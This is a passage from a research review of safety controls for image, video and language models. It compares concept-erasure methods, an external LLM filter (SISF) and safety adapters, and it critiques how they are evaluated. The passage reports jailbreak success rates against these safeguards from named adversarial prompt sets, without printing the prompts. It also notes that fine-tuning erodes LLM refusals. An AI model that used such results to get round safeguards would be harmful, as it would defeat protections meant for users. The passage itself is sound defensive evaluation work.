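| ZeroScope | VideoEraser | 21.8% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| ZeroScope | SAFREE | 21.3% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| ZeroScope | Uni-AdaVD | 13.4% | 5.0% | 13.3% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| CogVideoX | None | 26.2% | 56.6% | 28.8% | 72.0% | 63.3% |
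| CogVideoX | VideoEraser | 16.9% | 18.3% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 24.5% |
| CogVideoX | SAFREE | 16.2% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 36.0% | 27.8% |
| CogVideoX | Uni-AdaVD | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 28.0% | 23.5% |

Uni-AdaVD did best in eight of the ten comparisons, and VideoEraser did best in the other two. Many of the differences are small. The terrorism figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 prompts, so Uni-AdaVD's lead over VideoEraser in that category on CogVideoX is a single video.

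These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. On CogVideoX, SAFREE removed about 80% of racist videos in this test but only about 12% in Yoon and colleagues' test. Yoon and colleagues also judged 76% of the unprotected model's videos for sexual prompts unsafe, compared with 29% here. The two teams must have judged or generated the videos differently. Both found that SAFREE reduces unsafe video in every category they share, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The table also doesn't show whether the controls damage harmless videos, which they could do by making the motion less smooth without spoiling any single frame.

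As with images, Uni-AdaVD is *same rule, new hooks* on ZeroScope's U-Net and partly *same recipe, refitted* on CogVideoX's transformer.

A video can also be harmful when none of its individual frames is. A raised hand in one frame and a turned head in a later one may together show a slap. An image classifier that checks frames separately can be applied unchanged to any video generator, but it would miss this. SAFREE and Uni-AdaVD are more likely to prevent such harm if the prompt names the act, because they weaken the text's influence on the whole clip. If the prompt doesn't name it, they have little to act on. Uni-AdaVD doesn't alter temporal attention, which links the frames. The SafeSora categories do not separate this kind of harm from harm visible in a single frame, so neither study measures how well the methods handle it.

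### An external layer for language models

Controls outside a language model are easier to move between models than controls inside an image generator, because both the prompt and the answer are text. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) proposes SISF, which surrounds a model with two filters. The first compares each prompt with an initially empty list of rules. If no rule blocks the prompt, the model writes an answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the prompt and answer together before the user receives anything. When GPT-4o blocks an answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule so that the first filter can catch similar prompts. Each rule is either a text pattern or a reference vector with a similarity threshold.

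Slater tested three small models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, starting with no rules each time.

| Model | Refused by itself | Not refused | Harmful answers delivered | Rules written | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.8% | 443 | 3 | 223 | 2.31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.1% | 171 | 1 | 62 | 1.92% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 83.7% | 85 | 0 | 46 | 0.38% |

The result hardly depends on how often the model refuses by itself, but it is mostly due to GPT-4o. Slater acknowledges that the attack success rate would stay low without any rules. The rules mainly save time and money, since checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes about a second. In another experiment, Slater let the system write rules on half of AdvBench and then froze them. They blocked 68.5% of the other half before the model answered. Both halves consist of direct requests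 from the same collection, so this is little evidence of how well the rules would block disguised ones.

The false positive rates apply to the learned rules. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless exchanges, so a full system may wrongly block more than the table suggests. Slater also says the later experiments used GPT-4o to measure results, so harmful answers it failed to flag may not have been counted.

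GPT-4o's part of the method is the *same artefact* on every model. As tested, the rules are *same recipe, refitted*, because Slater built a new list for each model. The rules need only the prompt, so a developer could also reuse a list unchanged. When Slater checked one model's rules against another's failures, Mistral's rules would have caught Gemma's only failure, Phi-3's one of Mistral's three, and Gemma's none of those three. Slater sensibly suggests pooling rules from several models, but four failures are far too few to show how well rules transfer.

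### Adapters for models that keep changing

Fine-tuning a language model on new data can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety adapter once and attaches it to successive fine-tuned versions of the same model. It weakens the safety of a copy of the original model, then trains the adapter to make the copy respond like the original. Finally, it keeps only the layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.

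To attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model, they learn one number $\alpha_\ell$ for each remaining layer from a few examples:

$$\Delta W_\ell = \alpha_\ell\, \Delta W_\ell^{\text{safe}}$$

The update $\Delta W_\ell^{\text{safe}}$ stays fixed, so the new training only strengthens or weakens it.

The researchers tested five models, each fine-tuned on four tasks. Across three sets of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5 points with almost no change in task accuracy. The reduction was 17.5 to 26 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 3 to 8 on Llama-3-8B. With the adapter, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to 28% to 48% of requests, depending on the task and test set, which is roughly the same as its 33% to 41% before fine-tuning. On average, however, the five models ended up safer than before fine-tuning.

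SafeGene is a *shared component* that needs a little refitting. Wang and colleagues limit it to a family of models with compatible architecture, and in their tests each adapter was shared only among versions of one model. They extracted separate adapters even for the two sizes of Qwen2.5. Safe-Control's patch for image generators has a similar limit.

### Passing on safety from pretraining

Developers usually add safety after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text. Some researchers build it in during pretraining by rewriting unsafe documents and adding examples of refusals. Safety built in this way survives fine-tuning better, but it is expensive to produce and can make the model less capable. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can Native Safety Travel?* whether the safety of one such model, SafeLM-1.7B, could be transferred to other models.

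The ordinary model, or student, writes an answer to a safety-related prompt. At each token, SafeLM supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and the student learns to match them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\Big]$$

Here $p_l$ is the student's distribution at position $l$ and $q_l$ is SafeLM's. Obliviate has a similar loss, but it trains on pictures made by the frozen model. Shang and colleagues use the student's own answers so that SafeLM can correct the mistakes the student makes.

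After this training, the researchers gave the 1.7-billion-parameter student the usual safety training and then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The success rate of attacks on it rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model given only the usual safety training. The student averaged 48.2% on three tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM. Shang and colleagues report that SafeLM also improved two larger Llama models, which split text into tokens differently, after they aligned the two vocabularies.

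Unlike SafeGene, this approach works across model families, but it trains the student's weights. It is therefore *same recipe, refitted* and does not meet the definition of a model-agnostic control. Its advantage is that safety pretraining, the most resource-intensive step, is needed only once, and developers can reuse the same small teacher for each new model.

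## How well do safety controls generalise across model families?

Most studies of safety controls differ in their prompts, detectors and settings, so a result on FLUX in one paper is not comparable with a result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in another. Zhou and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They ran nine methods on more than one type of generator, with the same prompts (I2P), detector (NudeNet) and threshold. The generators were Stable Diffusion 1.4 (U-Net), FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (diffusion transformers), and Switti-AR (autoregressive).

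### Nine methods, four generators

The first row of the table gives the number of detections for the unprotected generator, and the other rows give the percentage by which each method reduced that number. A dash means the paper has no result.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (detections) | 406 | 460 | 351 | 86 |
| ESD | 80% | 18% | 45% | – |
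| Concept Ablation | 34% | 19% | 40% | – |
| SPM | 70% | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| EraseAnything | – | 73% | 89% | – |
| UCE | 86% | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| RECE | 90% | 67% | 69% | – |
| SAFREE | 86% | 64% | 77% | 37% |
| AdaVD | 77% | 37% | 79% | 30% |
| Uni-AdaVD | 94% | 68% | 83% | 64% |

Every method tested on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX did worse on FLUX, but by widely varying amounts. SAFREE and Uni-AdaVD each kept about three quarters of their effect, while ESD kept less than a quarter. Most methods did better on Stable Diffusion 3 than on FLUX, and Concept Ablation and AdaVD even did slightly better on Stable Diffusion 3 than on 1.4. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are both diffusion transformers, so knowing that a generator has this architecture is not enough to predict how well a control will work on it.

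EraseAnything had the best results on both transformers. It was designed for such models and trains new adapters for each one, so its lead supports building a method around the architecture rather than porting an old one. The methods that did best on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were SalUn, ReCARE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which all fine-tune the model and left between 5 and 20 of the 406 detections. Zhou and colleagues did not test these methods on the other generators. They measured resistance to adversarial prompts only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where 27% of such prompts still succeeded against Uni-AdaVD. For FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, they show only sample pictures.

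SAFREE reduced detections by 37% on Switti-AR and 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but similar numbers remained (54 and 58) because Switti-AR started with far fewer. A company choosing a generator cares mostly about how many remain, and by that measure the two models are about equally safe. The percentage reduction is needed to judge whether SAFREE works on autoregressive models.

Even the percentage reduction depends partly on how many detections a generator produces before the control is applied. Suppose NudeNet wrongly flags 20 harmless pictures on every generator, with or without the control. A perfect control would then show a 95% reduction on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 77% on Switti-AR. Nobody has measured how many false detections these totals contain, so some of the apparent loss of effectiveness on Switti-AR may not be real.

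The side effects are also hard to compare. The paper gives no FID for the unprotected models, so the score presumably measures how far each method's pictures of COCO captions depart from the original model's. For SAFREE it was 21 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 29 on FLUX, 41 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 44 on Switti-AR. For Uni-AdaVD it was 17, 24, 39 and 36. The controls seem to change harmless pictures more on the newer generators while removing less nudity, but the pictures still seem to match their captions, since the CLIP score shows no similar trend. With SAFREE it fell by 1.6 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3 on the others, and with Uni-AdaVD it never fell by more than 0.7.

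### What NudeNet counts as nudity

NudeNet's habit of counting armpits, bellies and feet matters more on newer generators. Buttocks, female breasts and genitals make up 43% of the body parts it found in pictures from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 27% on FLUX and only 14% on Stable Diffusion 3. Counting only the more explicit parts gives a different picture:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti-AR |
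|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355 | 230 | 77 | 24 |
| ESD | 36 | 159 | 80 | – |
| UCE | 16 | 58 | 61 | 19 |
| EraseAnything | – | 43 | 14 | – |
| SAFREE | 25 | 40 | 29 | 15 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 11 | 58 | 36 | 14 |

(These are counts of body parts. The totals in the earlier table are smaller than the sum of all the parts, probably because they count pictures.)

On this count, SAFREE did better than Uni-AdaVD on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and ESD removed nothing on Stable Diffusion 3. Uni-AdaVD also declines more steeply from the U-Net to the other generators, from 97% to 75%, 53% and 42%. The numbers for Stable Diffusion 3 and Switti-AR are small, so a gap of a few detections means little. Still, the ranking depends on whether armpits are counted, so it is not a firm basis for choosing a control.

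Even on one generator, the choice of detector can change which safety control appears to work better. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) checked the same pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with both NudeNet, restricted to explicit labels, and ImageGuard, which is built on a multimodal language model. NudeNet flagged 30% of the unprotected model's pictures and ImageGuard flagged 51%. RECE left less nudity than ESD according to ImageGuard (6.3% against 8.0%) but more according to NudeNet (4.7% against 3.0%). The percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 pictures, which would make each gap only five pictures.

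Kim, Cha and colleagues prefer ImageGuard because earlier research found that older detectors often misjudge synthetic images. If these errors also vary between generators, as seems likely, the detector causes part of any measured difference between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, PAIR, resembles ESD but trains the model towards a clothed version of the same picture instead of its output for an empty prompt. PAIR did best under both detectors. The main experiments all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev are in an appendix.

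### Other harms and other concepts

For harms other than nudity, Zhou and colleagues used the Q16 classifier, but only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. The table gives the reduction in the share of pictures flagged, again calculated from their figures.

| I2P category | SAFREE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAFREE, FLUX | Uni-AdaVD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Uni-AdaVD, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 46% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
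| Harassment | 59% | 9% | 62% | 38% |
| Violence | 75% | 21% | 88% | 50% |
| Self-harm | 79% | 17% | 84% | 24% |
| Sexual | 96% | 12% | 97% | 57% |
| Shocking | 70% | 14% | 77% | 21% |
| Illegal activity | 57% | 9% | 61% | 30% |

The loss is much larger in Q16's counts than in NudeNet's nudity counts. SAFREE's average reduction fell from 69% to 19% and Uni-AdaVD's from 76% to 38%. By Q16's count, SAFREE hardly works on FLUX except against hate, although the NudeNet totals alone would suggest that it carries over reasonably well.

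The two detectors give conflicting results for sexual content. SAFREE reduced such content on FLUX by 64% according to NudeNet but by 12% according to Q16. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet found almost the same amount of nudity with UCE as with SAFREE, while Q16 flagged 24.7% of the images generated from sexual prompts with UCE and 1.9% with SAFREE. The two measurements may cover different prompts, and Q16 responds to more than nudity, but neither difference obviously explains a gap that large.

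Changing the generator also changes which harms are common. Unprotected FLUX produced fewer flagged images than Stable Diffusion 1.4 for sexual prompts (12.2% against 51.7%) but more for hateful ones (36.4% against 20.9%). A developer who switched from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX and tested only for nudity would miss the increase in hateful images.

Success with one kind of concept does not predict success with another, either. ESD barely reduced nudity on FLUX, yet it removed Snoopy almost as well as Uni-AdaVD did. The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.1 to 20.9 with ESD and to 20.1 with Uni-AdaVD, though ESD did far more damage to pictures of dogs, with an FID of 70 against Uni-AdaVD's 9. UCE showed the opposite pattern, reducing nudity by 65% but leaving Snoopy mostly intact, with a CLIP score of 26.0. The port of ESD to FLUX therefore worked on a concept that the prompt names but failed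 on one that the prompt often leaves out. The same distinction led ESD's designers to publish two variants for the U-Net.

### Rival methods in a competitor's hands

Zhou and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from each method's published code, unless they state otherwise. For Uni-AdaVD, they chose a strength for each generator and fitted thresholds to each layer of the transformers. This is normal practice, and researchers cannot reasonably be expected to tune eight competing methods as carefully as their own. But it means the paper compares a control adapted to each generator with controls that mostly were not.

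Two teams ranked the same methods differently on FLUX. In Zhou and colleagues' test, UCE did far better than ESD and Concept Ablation. When Lee and colleagues compared the methods to test their retrained CLIP encoder, UCE did worst. It reduced unsafe images on their I2P prompts by only 27%, compared with 36% for ESD and 60% for Concept Ablation. Both teams had to choose which layers of FLUX to train or edit, and those choices may have affected the results more than the methods did.

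A second case is *prototype-guided concept erasure*, a method of steering the sampler that Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The method represents each harmful concept by 16 *prototypes* because a broad concept has many forms. Violence can mean blood, a gunfight or a riot, and a control that represents it by one direction may catch only the blood.

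The researchers write 400 prompts that contain a harmful concept and, for each, a counterpart that keeps the scene but drops the concept. The generator produces four pictures for every prompt, using the same starting noise for both members of a pair. CLIP's image encoder turns the pictures into vectors, and subtracting the harmless picture's vector from the harmful one's leaves mostly the concept. A clustering algorithm sorts these differences into 16 groups. The centre of each group is a prototype, but it is in CLIP's image space and the generator takes text as input, so the researchers train a short sequence of token vectors until CLIP's text encoder gives it nearly the same direction as the prototype.

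During generation, the method finds the prototype $p$ that is most similar to the user's prompt $c$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the sampler subtracts it:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\big] - \beta\big[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

This is ordinary guidance with an extra term, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the term pushes away from the prototype. Unlike a fixed negative prompt, it leaves most harmless prompts alone and uses the description that fits the request. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the share of I2P pictures that Q16 flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE.

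The prototypes also reflect the generator's biases. Of the 16 for "illegal activity", five are mainly about graffiti, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the captions in Stable Diffusion's training data. Three of those for "hate" lie closest to words such as "patriotic" and "merica". A prompt for a mural or a Fourth of July parade might therefore trigger an unwanted correction. Prototypes drawn from a newer generator's pictures would have different biases, so their side effects would need testing again too.

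Attack success rates on two further generators look excellent:

| Generator | Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 53% | 71% | 34% |
| SDXL | SAFREE | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| SDXL | Prototypes | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 65% | 72% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SAFREE | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prototypes | 31% | 9% | 8% |

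However, all twelve figures for the unprotected generators and SAFREE match, after rounding, those that Yoon and colleagues published for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, so Cai and colleagues seem to have copied them. If they ran their own method on version 3.5, as the label says, the lower half of the table compares two different generators. If they ran it on version 3, the comparison is sounder but the label is wrong. They also do not explain how they fitted prototypes for T5, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses alongside CLIP and which has no matching image encoder.

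In Cai and colleagues' test of the prototype method, 6.7% of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against it. When Zhou and colleagues later ran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator it was developed on, an average of 60.7% succeeded across three versions of that prompt set. The second test was probably harder, since the success rate against SAFREE also rose between the two papers, from 22.4% to 46.3%, but that cannot easily explain a ninefold increase. A method can therefore do much worse in a competitor's test even when the generator stays the same, so if a competitor reports a similar loss on a new generator, the change of generator may explain little of it.

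### Test prompts that have gone stale

A low attack success rate is evidence that a control works only if the prompts still produce unsafe images without it. *InGuard* reports how often several published prompt sets produce pornographic images on five recent generators with no protection. The vision-language model Qwen3.7-Plus judged the images.

| Generator | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | Six-CD | Ring-A-Bell | RevGen |
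|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 11.2% | 16.5% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 26.1% | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 25.5% | 12.8% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 76.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 11.2% | 52.8% | 30.5% |
| InternVL-U | 4.7% | 4.3% | 17.0% | 44.8% | 47.1% |

Different teams found that MMA-Diffusion prompts succeed 88% to 96% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.2-klein they succeed only 1.24% of the time, so a control that did nothing on that model would score better than almost any real control does on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

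The decline does not mean that the newer generators are safe. InGuard's own set, RevGen, still produced pornographic pictures from FLUX.2-klein 30.5% of the time, and more often from the other four. MMA-Diffusion tuned its prompts against early versions of Stable Diffusion, and many of them evidently depend on features that the newer models lack. Ring-A-Bell also worked with early versions, yet its prompts still succeed about half the time, so age alone does not make a set useless. Six-CD shows the decline especially clearly. It kept a prompt only if at least four of five pictures were unsafe, but on the recent models the share of unsafe pictures is between 11% and 55%.

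Stale prompts also make it hard to tell a good control from a useless one. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a success rate of 1.24% means about 12 unsafe pictures. A control that stopped half of them would leave six, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. At RevGen's rate of 30.5%, the same control would cut 305 unsafe pictures to about 152, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is one reason to read GuardPaint's results on FLUX.1-dev cautiously, since MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded only 4.25% of the time on that model without protection.

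A vision-language model wrote RevGen's prompts by describing real pictures in English and Chinese. The prompts contain no tricks aimed at a particular encoder, so they should keep working for longer. They also produce more varied pictures than Ring-A-Bell's prompts. The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct kinds of image a collection contains. Ring-A-Bell's pictures scored between 12 and 16, depending on the generator, so a control that passes a test on Ring-A-Bell has been tested on about a dozen kinds of picture. RevGen's pictures scored 53 to 80 on the three generators where RevGen ranked first.

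### Offensive words inside pictures

New abilities can bring harms that older tests don't cover. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not write legibly, but Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and the autoregressive Infinity can. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* shows that all three newer models will put slurs, insults and sexual terms on signs and posters when prompted. Image filters miss these pictures because they are harmless apart from the text. The table gives the share of such pictures that each kind of detector flagged.

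| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion's filter | Text recognition with Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |

The MultiHeaded classifier did well on sexual content in AI-generated images in UnsafeBench, but here it missed more than four fifths of the images from every generator. Both image classifiers can be moved to FLUX without code changes, but they fail because they were not trained to read text in images.

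Reading the lettering first and then classifying the words works much better, but it depends on the generator's spelling. A misspelt slur can get past the text classifier and still be obvious to a person, so detection is best on FLUX, which renders text most clearly. Meaning can also depend on the scene, as with "yellow fever", which is a disease on a hospital wall but can be a sexual remark beside a picture of Asian people.

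An ordinary prompt check may be the best defence for a hosted service. Detoxify recognised every offensive word in the test prompts. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* objects that a prompt check misses context-dependent phrases, blocks some harmless users, adds delay and is easy to remove from a model that people run themselves. These are fair points, but only the last rules out the check, and it does not apply when a company runs the model on its own servers.

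Methods that change the model did not garble offensive lettering while sparing harmless lettering. AURA, which dampens the language-model neurons that respond to toxic text, changed offensive lettering only slightly more than harmless lettering (2.56 against 2.20 on the paper's measure of change). Safe-CLIP, a retrained text encoder, damaged both about equally (2.77 against 2.75). ESD appeared to be more selective, but the researchers could test it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose lettering was illegible both before and after the edit. Its apparent advantage is therefore a result of testing it on a model too old to produce legible offensive text.

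The study deliberately leaves out run-time controls such as Safe Latent Diffusion, so there is no direct evidence on SAFREE or Uni-AdaVD. These two may not keep offensive words out of images, because they suppress a word's meaning and a generator may need only the spelling to copy the word onto a sign. The researchers' own remedy is to retrain CLIP on pairs of offensive words and similar-looking harmless ones. This remedy depends on the text encoder, and they say it does not apply directly to autoregressive models such as Infinity.

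### A test on a family the designers never saw

Most published comparisons measure how well a control works after someone has adapted it to a generator, but a developer with a new model needs to know how well it works before adaptation. The closest test so far is of a retrained text encoder, which Lee and colleagues loaded into FLUX without adjusting it. However, they chose FLUX because it already used the original version of that encoder.

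In a proper test, the designers would freeze the control's code, list of unsafe terms, strength and thresholds before anyone ran the new generator. For a detector such as CSTI, which has to be fitted to each generator, they would instead freeze the fitting procedure, including the number of examples and the rule for choosing a layer. The testers would report one result with the old settings, wherever the control can run with them, and another after a fixed amount of refitting, such as one day on one graphics card. The difference between the two results would show how much the control depends on refitting.

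The held-out generator should differ from the development models in its denoiser, text encoder and origin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is too similar to version 1.4 to test a control built on that version, and FLUX.1-schnell is too similar to FLUX.1-dev. The test should include more than one unfamiliar generator, because the same methods performed so differently on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. People with no stake in any of the methods should write the code that connects each method to the generators, or each method's designers should write their own without seeing the test prompts.

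Testing a control on a new generator requires prompts that make that generator produce unsafe pictures, but selecting those prompts can make the control look more effective than it is. Suppose every prompt in a collection has a 30% chance of producing an unsafe picture. A tester generates one picture for each prompt, keeps the prompts whose pictures were unsafe, then turns the control on and generates again with new noise. About 30% of the new pictures will be unsafe even if the control does nothing, so it will seem to have cut the rate from 100% to 30%. The tester can avoid this mistake by also rerunning the generator without the control, using the same new noise, and comparing the two sets of new pictures.

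Two different kinds of detector should judge the results, and people should check a sample from each generator, because a detector's error rate may differ between generators. The harms tested should include violence and offensive text within images as well as nudity. At least half the prompts should cover harmless subjects, such as boxing, surgery and swimwear, that are close to the forbidden ones, because a control with a badly set threshold can spoil harmless pictures as easily as it can let unsafe ones through.
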